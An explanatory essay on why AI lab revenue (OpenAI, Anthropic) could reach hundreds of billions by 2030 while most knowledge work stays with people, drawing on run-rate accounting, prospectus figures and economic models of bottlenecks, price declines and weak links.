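# AI company revenue and the automation of knowledge work: why the first could run far ahead of the second by 2030

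## The forecast and what its two halves mean

On 2 December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the people who build AI systems, predicted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI models would be earning "100s of billions in revenue" by 2030 but would not have "automated all knowledge work" (Patel, 2025). Knowledge work is paid work that mainly produces thought, text, code, analysis or decisions, and that people can mostly do at a computer, such as accounting, programming, law, design, management and much of science. Patel expected the revenue to come years before the automation, although one might expect the two to rise together because employers pay for AI to get work done.

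Patel reasons from his own past mistakes. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Since then researchers had built models that had general understanding, could pick up a task from a few examples, and could reason step by step. Each of these abilities had once looked like the last missing piece, but office workers still had their jobs. Patel expects the same thing to happen with continual learning, which means gaining lasting skill from experience on the job, as human workers do. He thinks AI companies will have made real progress on it by 2030, and people will then notice some other ability that the models lack.

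He summarized this in terms of timelines, the field's word for forecasts of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Models grow "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", he wrote, but more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. He roughly defined AGI as AI that can "completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs".

Three past surprises are weak evidence for a fourth, and the past year has cast doubt on the remark about usefulness. In the weeks when Patel published it, programmers were starting to hand whole projects to coding agents, AI systems that work through a long task on their own. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalled that such agents arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, and that as far as he could tell nobody had made any progress on continual learning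 first. If what customers pay is a fair measure of usefulness, then usefulness in 2026 kept pace with the short-timeline forecasts. Patel can reply that his essay already treated coding as an exception, and that he associates AGI with trillions of dollars of revenue, which nobody is close to earning.

### Whose revenue, and over what period

Patel wrote of "labs" and "model companies", so his revenue figure probably covers only the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A wider count would add the firms that build applications on those models and the cloud companies that resell them, but it could count the same dollar twice. If a law firm pays $100 for a contract-drafting tool, and the tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 of that to use its model, the two sellers report a total of $160 in sales, though the law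 firm spent only $100.

The choice of which revenue to count makes about a twofold difference. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion a year. It also cited an estimate from the analysts at Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least two hundred billion, the whole market had almost reached Patel's figure, while the two companies alone were about halfway there.

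Even the narrow count mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the share that the cloud company passes on. The difference isn't trivial, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

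All of these yearly figures for the labs are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. The simplest version multiplies one month's sales by 12. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

A fast-growing company's run rate, which is its latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is well above what it has earned in any year so far. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion in January and grows 10% a month. In December its revenue would be about $2.85 billion, for a run rate of about $34 billion, but its revenue for the whole year would be only about $21 billion. A run rate is also not a forecast, because it assumes that monthly revenue stays the same, which it rarely does at these companies.

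Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two total roughly $131 billion, about three years before 2030.

### A task, a job and all jobs

The automation half of the forecast is harder to define, because "automated" can describe one of an accountant's tasks, the accountant's whole job, or nearly every job.

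Matching a client's bank entries to receipts is a task. It is automated once AI does the matching and nobody at the accounting firm checks it line by line. A complete tax return is a chain of such tasks, some of them tedious in ways that are hard to specify in advance. Patel (2025) used tax preparation as a yardstick in an earlier essay, from June 2025, giving even odds that by 2028 AI would handle his small business's taxes from end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes chasing receipts across different websites, emailing people who owe an invoice, filling out the form and sending it to the tax authority.

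An AI that could do all this would still not have automated the accountant's job. Over a year, an accountant remembers which client mixes household and business spending, judges which deductions would survive an audit, calms a worried owner, trains a junior colleague and signs the returns. AI fully automates the job when the firm can get all of this work done with no human needed. Patel's threshold for AGI requires full automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, including those of lawyers, programmers and editors.

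Patel argues that even a long list of automated tasks doesn't add up to an automated job, and he illustrates this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute that, but he objected that someone would have to build the training around the way this particular lab prepares its slides, and then build another round for the next small chore peculiar to the lab. A worker meets a hundred such chores a day, and they change daily. On this view, people are valuable because they pick such things up without anyone building a training programme for each.

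Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had taken the opposite side on Patel's podcast. He argued that even if AI progress stopped, white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that we should expect them to be automated within five years. Patel guessed that in the same scenario less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Both think companies could automate a great many tasks with existing models, but they disagree about how much of a job would remain.

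Bottleneck tasks are the parts of a job that AI cannot yet do, and they limit how much the whole job speeds up. Suppose AI takes over 80% of an accountant's hours and does that work instantly, while the other 20% consists of bottleneck tasks. She can now serve five times as many clients, and making the AI better at its 80% will not raise that number. Her uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a worker or a team, is five.

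If her firm finds five times as many clients, everyone stays. This is augmentation, in which a person keeps the job and does it faster or better with AI. If the firm has only the clients it had before, it needs one accountant where it used to need five. The other four lose their jobs to substitution, in which AI does work that the employer would otherwise have paid a person to do. In either case, nobody has automated the job of accountant. Patel's forecast could therefore come true even if a large share of knowledge workers had lost their jobs, so people who quote it as reassurance about employment are misreading it.

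The AI company's invoice also doesn't show whether AI has replaced workers, because a firm pays the same fee for the same usage whether it keeps five accountants or one.

### What models can do and what firms have done with them

Diffusion, the last of the basic terms, is the spread of an existing technology through firms and households. If software that could do everything an accountant does went on sale in 2028, business owners would still have to hear of it and trust it, insurers would have to decide who pays for its errors, and tax authorities would have to accept returns that no human had signed. Diffusion can also raise revenue without further research. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, the labs' revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while because more people would take up what already exists.

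Patel's definition of AGI concerns what AI is able to do, while his forecast concerns what AI will have done, and the two can differ because diffusion takes time. Suppose that in 2030 models could perform 95% of knowledge-work jobs but most employers had not yet handed the jobs over. The forecast would be correct, but Patel's explanation for it, that models lack abilities the jobs require, would be wrong. He thinks this is unlikely because AI as capable as a person would be easier for firms to bring in than new employees.

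The word "all" causes a smaller difficulty. Read strictly, it makes the forecast almost certain to come true, because one surviving profession would be enough. The 95% threshold is a fairer test, but it leaves open which jobs to count. If most accountants become supervisors of accounting software, some people will say that AI has automated the old job and others that the job has changed. Measuring against the jobs that existed when Patel wrote avoids most of this disagreement.

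### Who expects what

The people who expect automation soon mostly believe that capability compounds. AI that is useful for AI research speeds up AI progress, as Redwood Research noted in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, and the faster progress yields more useful AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calls this camp the alarmed. It includes in the camp Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, the economist Anton Korinek, and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman. It says the camp expects AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, which is a good deal less than automating 95% of jobs. Some people expect faster progress. In a reply to Patel's June essay, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave even odds that by the end of 2028 AI would learn on the job as flexibly as people do. Patel's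 date was 2032.

Patel thinks automation will come late because models lack abilities that jobs need, especially continual learning. In the December essay, he still expected AGI within a decade or two, and wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a longer wait and attribute much of it to slow-moving firms and institutions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They expect its transformative effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). The Carnegie Endowment places them in a patient camp with the economist Daron Acemoglu, and lists both brittle models and friction inside organisations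 among that camp's reasons. They therefore agree with part of Patel's diagnosis, although he rejects most of their explanation.

Another view, about revenue alone, is that growth will flatten. You and Bye present the case for it without endorsing it. On this view, the growth in 2026 was a single spurt that began when coding agents became good enough to rely on, much as ChatGPT's launch had set off an earlier one. Annual growth would then slow from a tripling to a doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20 or 30% typical of a mature technology giant. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Flattening revenue would fit best with late automation but doesn't require it. If competition between labs drove prices down fast enough, AI could take over more and more work while the labs' revenue stayed flat.

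These camps also disagree about whether new jobs will appear as quickly as AI removes old ones. The Carnegie Endowment counts the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among the optimists on this question. The answer matters greatly to the people who now do the work, but it does not affect whether Patel is right, because an accountant's job that AI has fully automated stays automated whatever the accountant does next.

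## Economic theory: how revenue can grow while people keep most of the work

Patel's belief that models still lack important abilities rests partly on the labs' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, Patel wrote in the December essay, and if models could do the same work, firms would willingly spend trillions a year on them. The labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small. Patel concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

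In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti offer a way to estimate total pay for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and for a thought experiment they assume, without measuring it, that half of this is pay for cognitive work. Cognitive pay would then be a third of GDP, or around $10 trillion a year in the United States. A third of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion, would be $40 trillion. That is probably too high, because a smaller share of workers in poorer countries have office jobs. A round $30 trillion seems reasonable, though it could easily be $10 trillion too high or too low.

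OpenAI and Anthropic ended 2025 with combined run-rate revenue of roughly $30 billion. Knowledge workers' total wages were about a thousand times that, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than to Patel's four. A gap of four orders would require knowledge workers to earn $300 trillion a year, more than twice world output. The error barely weakens his argument, since a thousandfold gap is still enormous. But by autumn 2026, the two companies' combined run rate had reached about $131 billion and the gap had shrunk to about 230-fold. It is unclear how much of that change came from AI taking over work.

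### One revenue figure, many amounts of automation

A short identity separates the things that revenue mixes together:

R = W × s × p + N

R is the labs' yearly revenue. W is the wage bill for knowledge work, meaning what all of that work would cost at today's wages if people did it. AI does a share s of the work at a price p relative to the wage, so p = 0.1 means a firm pays a lab ten cents for work that would have cost a dollar in wages. N is the revenue that doesn't come from replacing labour. It includes revenue from advertising, which OpenAI plans to expand, and from chatbots that people use for entertainment. It also includes revenue from new demand, such as an app that a hobbyist would never have paid a programmer to build.

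With W at $30 trillion and N at zero, very different worlds produce the same revenue:

| Share of knowledge work AI does (s) | Price relative to the wage (p) | Labs' yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | $300 billion |
| 10% | 0.1 | $300 billion |
| 100% | 0.01 | $300 billion |

Every row would satisfy the revenue half of Patel's forecast. In the top row, AI does very little knowledge work and the labs charge as much as a person would, which few buyers would accept unless the AI were faster or better. In the bottom row, AI does all knowledge work for 1% of what people would charge, and the other half of the forecast has failed completely. Revenue alone therefore doesn't show how much work AI has automated.

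Revenue does set a lower bound on the share of knowledge work that AI does. If firms pay no more for AI than they would pay a person, p is at most 1, so s must be at least (R − N) / W. With revenue of $131 billion and N at zero, that minimum is about 0.4% of knowledge work, which is too low to be of much use. Revenue sets no matching upper bound. If AI work cost one hundredth of the wage, the same revenue would mean that AI was already doing 44% of knowledge work, an implausibly high share.

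The identity also shows that Patel's argument depends on p not falling too far. He expects AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 95% of knowledge-work jobs, to bring in trillions of dollars. If AI actually did that share of the work, revenue would pass $1 trillion only if p stayed above about 3.5 cents on the dollar. Patel is surely right that firms would be *willing* to pay trillions for such an AI, but what they actually paid would depend on competition. A firm willing to pay $80,000 a year for a digital accountant will pay $800 if a rival lab offers one at that price, and Patel himself predicts that competition between labs will stay fierce.

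Computers have already followed a similar path. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American private-business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold. Firms used computers for more and more work, but the price fell so fast that they ended up spending a smaller share of their income on them.

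### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

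The cost falls fastest when an ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until rivals catch up. If they are right, p for any kind of work starts high and drops quickly, and a lab has to keep adding new abilities to maintain its revenue.

If AI did the same work this year as last year and its price fell 13-fold, revenue of $131 billion would shrink to about $10 billion. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in about eleven months. So AI took on far more work, customers moved to more expensive models for harder work, or probably both. We can't determine how much each contributed from revenue alone.

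Other methods give much smaller price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores to estimate what buyers pay for a given quality. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjustment for quality, prices roughly halved each year, far short of a 13-fold decline. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use more tokens (the fragments of text by which labs charge), and that increase outpaced the fall in the price per token.

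These results are compatible, since a buyer gets Epoch's 13-fold saving only by keeping the task fixed and switching to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears. Earlier estimates also varied widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, cites yearly price declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Benchmarks are also a shaky basis for these estimates. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions models may have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price decline changed by two thirds of its original value.

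Zhu's price per completed task is more relevant to automation, because an employer choosing between a person and AI compares the cost of finished work. But it still leaves out some costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira pointed out that someone using AI for open-ended work also pays for failed attempts, for checking, and for the person who signs off on the result. I expect those costs to fall slowly.

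The price could even rise. In another essay, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter, Patel argued that AI is cheap next to human labour partly because it can't yet do much of what the best people do. Once it can, demand for valuable uses will push up the price of computing power, perhaps tenfold or more, until robots can make enough chips to bring it down again. In that case p would stay high for some years, and full automation would bring in the trillions that Patel expects.

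### Bottleneck tasks and the demand for cheaper work

Cheaper AI makes it easier to hand over the tasks that AI can do, but it doesn't help with the bottleneck tasks. Suppose an accountant needs 40 hours for a batch of tax returns. She spends 30 hours collecting documents, entering figures and checking sums, and ten making judgement calls and talking to clients. If AI does the 30 hours of routine work instantly and at no cost, each batch still needs ten hours of her time, so she finishes four batches in a 40-hour week instead of one.

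That is a fourfold gain from automating 75% of the job. In general, if AI takes over a fraction a of the hours, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − a). The actual gain is usually smaller. If she spends six hours a batch checking the AI's work, a batch takes 16 hours and her output rises only 2.5-fold.

Whether her colleagues keep their jobs depends on how many more tax returns people buy when the price drops. Assume that labour was the only cost and that competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to clients, so the price falls to a quarter. Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant e, then cutting the price to a quarter multiplies sales by 4 to the power e. Each return now takes a quarter of the labour, so the number of accountants changes by the growth in sales divided by four:

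| Elasticity of demand | Returns sold | Accountants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as many | half as many |
| 1 | four times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | eight times as many | twice as many |

The AI is equally capable in all three rows and takes over the same tasks. Tax returns probably belong near the top of the table, since hardly anyone needs more than one. Software may belong nearer the bottom, because firms would commission many more programs if programmers cost less. If the accounting firm kept part of the saving as profit, its price would fall less and its sales would grow less, so in every row it would need fewer accountants than the table shows.

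The lab's revenue can rise while people keep their jobs, and on some assumptions the two go together. Suppose the lab charges a dollar per return, too little to affect the price much. It then earns four times as much when the elasticity is 1.5 as when it is 0.5, because the firm processes four times as many returns. So the lab earns more in the case where the profession grows.

### Weak links in the whole economy

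The same reasoning applies to whole economies, and economists have used it to argue that AI's effects will be small. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti recount. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, and both of these predate the coding agents of late 2025.

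Jones and Tonetti built a model in which every task is essential. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, and the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, hold everything else back. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of GDP. Total output then grows by a factor of

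(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Automating all cognitive work, whose share of GDP (c) is a third, would raise GDP by only a little under a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3.

The result depends heavily on σ. Automating cognitive work raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. At 1, output becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Most of these studies give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ must be lower. But the studies describe the machines of past decades, and AI may be easier to substitute for people. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the useful work that office workers who lost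 their jobs would presumably do instead.

The model also implies that AI revenue can shrink as AI does more of the work. With perfect competition, the share of GDP spent on a group of tasks is proportional to that group's output, relative to total output, raised to the power (σ − 1) / σ. At σ = 0.3 that power is about −2.3, so if the output of cognitive work doubles relative to GDP, spending on it falls by about 80% as a share of GDP. As cognitive output goes to infinity, the share goes to zero. In the model's extreme case, knowledge work is fully automated and whoever supplies it earns practically no revenue. Real labs have some market power and wouldn't sell at cost, but the bottom row of the earlier table, with all the work done at a cent on the dollar, is possible in this theory.

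Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58% over the same period. As machines took over more tasks, the remaining ones became more valuable, and people continued to earn most of the income. This is probably the best historical support for the idea that automation can go very far while people keep most of the paid work.

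However, Jones and Tonetti got their task counts by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic", and some of their results are sensitive to it. They estimate that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1 points.

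### Jobs in which every task has to go right

Single jobs also have weak links. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described products that need many steps and are ruined by one bad step, so improving any step makes the others more valuable. He named the idea after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. David Autor applied it to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the people who do the remaining steps become worth more. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes his passage at length.

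Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb turned this into a model of AI and jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, explains how it works. A worker divides h hours evenly among n tasks. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it times a constant, a, and output is the product of these qualities, or (ah/n)^n. When AI takes over k tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

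Suppose a consultant splits 40 hours evenly among four tasks, every ten hours spent on a task adds 1 to its quality, and her output is the product of the four qualities. Working alone, she produces 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over two tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 2 and output to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the AI is only half as good as she was, output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before. So even mediocre AI can be worth using, because it lets the worker concentrate on fewer tasks.

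The same arithmetic helps explain why a firm might leave her the last task. Once AI does three of the four tasks, she spends all 40 hours on the remaining one, so its quality is 4 and output is still 4. If AI takes that one too, at quality 1, output drops to 1. The firm saves her salary but loses three quarters of its output. It will replace her only if her salary is more than the value of the lost output.

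In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude that workers' income can rise while AI takes over part of their job, and that indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could affect, will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another. Their model assumes that quality grows in proportion to time, without limit. I doubt that a consultant who spends four times as long with a client gives advice four times as good. If extra hours bring smaller and smaller improvements, AI can replace her on her last remaining task more easily than the model suggests.

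O-ring effects also influence what share of the wage bill AI could earn. Patel points out that the value of white-collar workers varies enormously, with a disproportionate part coming from the top percentile. An AI that matches the median worker would therefore be worth less than one would estimate from the number of workers it matches. By the same reasoning, Patel expects the impact to be "quite explosive" once models match the best people.

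AI's effect on a job depends on how the tasks fit together as well as how many of them AI can do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and shows that AI is most useful when it can do several in a row. In the paper's data, the steps that AI carries out cluster in such chains, and firms use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered among unsuitable ones. A job in which AI can do every second step may therefore change very little until a better model can do the steps in between and AI takes over a whole chain at once.

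### When the last bottleneck goes

The arguments so far explain why people keep their jobs while AI improves, but they also imply that this protection can end suddenly. If the demand elasticity in the accounting example is 1, then when AI takes over 75% of the hours, the price falls to a quarter, sales quadruple, and the firm needs as many accountants as before. At 90%, the price falls to a tenth, sales grow tenfold, and the firm still needs the same number. The number is also unchanged at 99%, so employment figures would show nothing unusual until AI took over the last task, when the firm would need no accountants.

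Firms also have the most reason to automate a job's last remaining task. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate, including software, training and integration. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the entire salary if this is the only task left. Imas takes this as a reason to worry more about truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, than about consultants, who have seven or eight.

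A reader replied to Imas that the argument should reassure consultants less than it seems to. Firms might wait until AI developers elsewhere had automated 19 of a job's 20 tasks, then pay to automate the last one and eliminate the job overnight. The reader warned white-collar workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". I think this is the strongest objection to treating bottleneck models as reassuring, because it uses the same models and considers what happens when the last bottleneck is removed.

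Jones and Tonetti find something similar for the economy as a whole. In one simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always do 5% of tasks, infinite automation of the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

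In a slower simulation, based on private business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. Growth follows practically the same path for 75 years whether or not AI eventually takes over every task. If this simulation is roughly right, we could learn almost nothing from a decade of ordinary growth figures about whether AI will take over the last tasks.

Many people who work on AI find these timescales far too long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. That disagreement is more about when AI will be able to do the remaining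 tasks than about the model, so no value of σ can settle it.

In theory, the last stages of automation could also be slow. Farboodi, Koh and Xia modelled an economy in which machines learn new tasks from data in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). Even when machines eventually take over every task in their model, the share that people do shrinks as a power law, so the decline keeps slowing. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for instance, going from 10% to 5% would take twice as long as going from 20% to 10%.

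Particular jobs can end suddenly while the decline across the economy stays slow, provided that different jobs have different last tasks. Tax accountants might lose their jobs in one year and patent lawyers six years later, and the total would fall smoothly. The risk is that many jobs share the same last task. Patel believes most office workers stay employed because they can learn on the job and models can't. If that is right, an AI that learned as well as people do would remove the bottleneck from thousands of occupations at about the same time.

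Patel expects such an AI to arrive gradually, with one lab making a start on continual learning, the others soon copying it, and human-level performance taking years more. A firm will pay far more to automate a job's last task than it paid for the earlier ones, because only then can it save the whole salary. If only one lab could automate that last task, its revenue could jump just as people lost their jobs. But if several labs reached that point within months of one another, competition would lower prices and their customers would keep most of that money.

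## What the companies' accounts show

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $2.1 billion a year. You and Bye have tracked the combined figure since then, and until August 2026 it grew faster in each period than in the one before:

| Date | Combined run-rate revenue | Growth since the row above, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
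| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | 2.4- to 2.9-fold |

The last row adds the autumn total given earlier to their series. The growth rate in that row is a range because the August total combines an Anthropic figure from the end of July with a slightly later one from OpenAI.

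You and Bye add the two companies together because Anthropic started far behind and overtook its rival, so its growth alone looks more remarkable than the industry's. They found no other specialist model developer with revenue of at least $1 billion a year. Google also develops models, but it sells them alongside many other products. Google Cloud grew 103%, according to Ehsan, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic and resells Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Adding its revenue to the table would count some of the same money twice.

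### Run rate and booked revenue

Until October 2026, most such figures came from leaks and fundraising announcements, and You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain. Anthropic provided better evidence on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so outsiders still depend on what the company tells investors and what reporters learn from them.

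Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment researcher's profile of the company, draws on the prospectus for the revenue that Anthropic actually booked in 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

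The first quarter's growth and loss are calculated by subtraction from Sacra's totals for longer periods. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about half the $9 billion run rate it had reached by year-end.

A similar gap appeared in autumn 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which comes to about $68 billion a year, yet Anthropic gave its run rate on 31 October as about $81 billion. If October's sales split between usage and subscriptions as they had earlier in the year, Anthropic's formula, with 28 days of usage fees in the first term and a month of subscriptions in the second, gave roughly:

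13 × $4.92 billion + 12 × $1.42 billion ≈ $81 billion

So a little over $6 billion of actual sales stands behind the $81 billion.

The $68 billion and $81 billion figures differ mostly because the first is annualized revenue for July through September and the second is the run rate in October. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, about $71 billion at the end of September. The quarter's $68 billion falls between them, as it should if the formula is sound. The spring figures are also consistent, since annualized second-quarter revenue was $46 billion and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on track for nearly $50 billion at the start of June.

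Anthropic warns that nobody outside the company has verified the number in its filing, that holidays can affect it, and that it can include revenue from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

### Two ways to book the same sale

The two labs book cloud sales differently, so the $81 billion and $50 billion figures are not directly comparable. If a bank buys $100 of AI through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 in revenue, while OpenAI would record $70 on the same terms.

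Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers. If Anthropic counted that revenue using OpenAI's method, and the providers passed on to Anthropic 80 cents of every dollar, its October run rate would be about $73 billion. At 20 cents, it would be about $49 billion, slightly below OpenAI's. The second assumption is extreme, but an outsider who hasn't seen the contracts can't tell how far ahead Anthropic is.

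Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that OpenAI's run rate came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting treatment. If so, accounting choices can change a lab's reported revenue by billions of dollars even if customers buy the same amount.

Anthropic's method is better for comparing AI spending with wages, because the bank in the example compares the whole $100 with what it would pay an employee. The combined figure of $131 billion is somewhat too low for this purpose, since it leaves out the cloud providers' share of OpenAI's sales.

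### What customers pay for

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the other $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Firms also buy subscriptions for their staff, so these figures don't show how much of the revenue came from businesses. In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, put the business share of revenue at roughly 80%.

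Until recently, OpenAI earned most of its money from consumers. In August, Axios expected businesses to supply over half of OpenAI's revenue by the end of the year (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026), and Blake reports that their share passed half in the third quarter. Total revenue rose by nearly 50% that quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue from businesses doubled, according to TechnoEdge's Japanese report *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破* (2026).

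These accounts imply that OpenAI's business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion in three months, while its other revenue grew from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Businesses supplied roughly three quarters of the growth. The figures are rounded and second-hand, so the exact share could be different, but it is clear enough that businesses supplied most of the growth.

If the business shares stayed at 80% and 50% into the autumn, businesses accounted for about $90 billion of the two companies' $131 billion run rate. Most of the remaining $40 billion came from people paying for chatbots, some of whom surely use them at work. If we assume that none of the $40 billion replaced labour and leave it out, the minimum share of knowledge work done by AI falls from about 0.4% to 0.3%.

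The share of business revenue that pays for software work is harder to establish. Anthropic (2025) announced during a funding round that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year in September 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar. Anthropic's total was above $9 billion by then and rising fast, so Claude Code brought in less than 28% of it.

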